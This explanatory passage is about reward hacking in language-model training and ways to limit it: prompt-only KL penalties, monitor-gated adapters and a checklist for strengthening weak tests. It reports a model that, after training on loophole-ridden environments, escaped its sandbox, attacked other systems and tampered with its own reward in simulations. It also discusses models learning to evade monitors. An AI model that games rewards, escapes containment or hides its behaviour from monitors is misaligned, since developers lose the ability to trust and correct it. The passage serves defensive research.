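By the end of this stage, the model completed 71.4% of the tasks in a separate office benchmark on all three attempts, up from 60.2% before training. In the next stage, the researchers used a gentler rule that ended the rollout at the first malformed call but subtracted only 0.1. They reported no further collapse in their main run. Either ending the rollout was the important part, or a model without the habit needed less pressure to avoid it, but no one ran a comparison to determine which.

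Zhang and colleagues classify this as weak grading rather than reward hacking because the malformed calls didn't earn the reward. The model's thinking mode was off, so the case isn't direct evidence about reasoning, but it does show why a partial penalty is a poor substitute for a rule that removes the reward, and why repairs may have to start from an earlier checkpoint. In CodeWorld, the researchers removed the leaked solutions, including old copies of the code and the version history that contained the fixes.

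### When repair can't keep pace

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it could not fix new hacks and faults as fast as they appeared. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system behind them and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In its September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

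Leaving the loopholes open can do much more harm than wasting training. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It didn't behave nearly as badly before this training. Pausing to repair environments, or dropping those that can't be repaired, is therefore probably the best response for a developer who has the resources.

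A developer who can't close a loophole might constrain how the model represents the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a KL penalty that applies only to the prompt, leaving the model free to change its response. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including those in the prompt, and the penalty keeps its predictions on the prompt close to the original model's. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%, the method kept them below 3%, with equal or better accuracy and no change to the reward.

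The researchers could also transfer or reduce hacking by swapping internal activations at the prompt between models. This suggests that a hacking model has partly learned to process the task differently. Since the penalty doesn't apply to the reasoning, it shouldn't remove mentions of hacking from it the way UK AISI observed with an ordinary KL penalty. This is an inference, because the paper's abstract reports no monitorability results.

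Another proposal, called "add, don't replace", would keep the monitor useful by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small adapter to avoid behaviour that the monitor flags. In use, the original model answers first. If the monitor flags the answer, the developers switch on the adapter and try again. The monitor's flags remain as informative as before because the original model never learns to evade them.

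Suppose the original model hacks in 5% of cases, the monitor catches 80% of those hacks, and the adapter corrects 90% of the ones caught. The remaining hack rate is 1.4%, with 1% from missed hacks and 0.4% from failed corrections. If the monitor catches only 18%, the remaining rate is about 4.2%, close to the original 5%. The adapter may also learn to produce hacks that the monitor misses, so a different monitor should check the second attempt. This approach is untested, and it works best for hacks that were already easy to catch.

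### The order of decisions for incomplete tests

For a coding task like the leap-year function, these findings suggest the following order:

1. **Search before training.** Ask capable models to pass the three tests without solving the task. Add tests that defeat whatever they find, such as 1900, 2000 and 2016, and check that a correct program still passes.
2. **Try the remaining hacks with reasoning switched off.** If the model can still produce a hack, repair the task or drop it. If the model needs a written plan, the task can stay in training while the repair is under way.
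3. **Estimate the time available.** A few runs of a smaller model can show roughly when a known hack would take over, so that audits happen well before then.
4. **Monitor from the first step, but keep the verdicts out of the reward.** The monitor should read the code as well as the reasoning, and a second tool should compare rollouts across steps. The share of hacks among rewarded rollouts matters more than their share of all rollouts.
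5. **Repair and go back.** When a new hack appears, add a test that catches it and restart from a checkpoint that predates its spread. Continuing from the current model is reasonable only if training has rewarded the hack rarely.
6. **Penalise only what the tests can't catch.** Measure how many hacks the detector misses, and keep a separate monitor that never influences training.
7. **Measure the monitor again before relying on it for assurance.** Give the finished model problems with the old, weak tests, identify its hacks with a much longer set of tests, and count how many the monitor catches from the reasoning. That rate belongs in the formula for the upper limit on hacking. If the model produces too few hacks to measure it, the case for the model has to rest on the longer tests.
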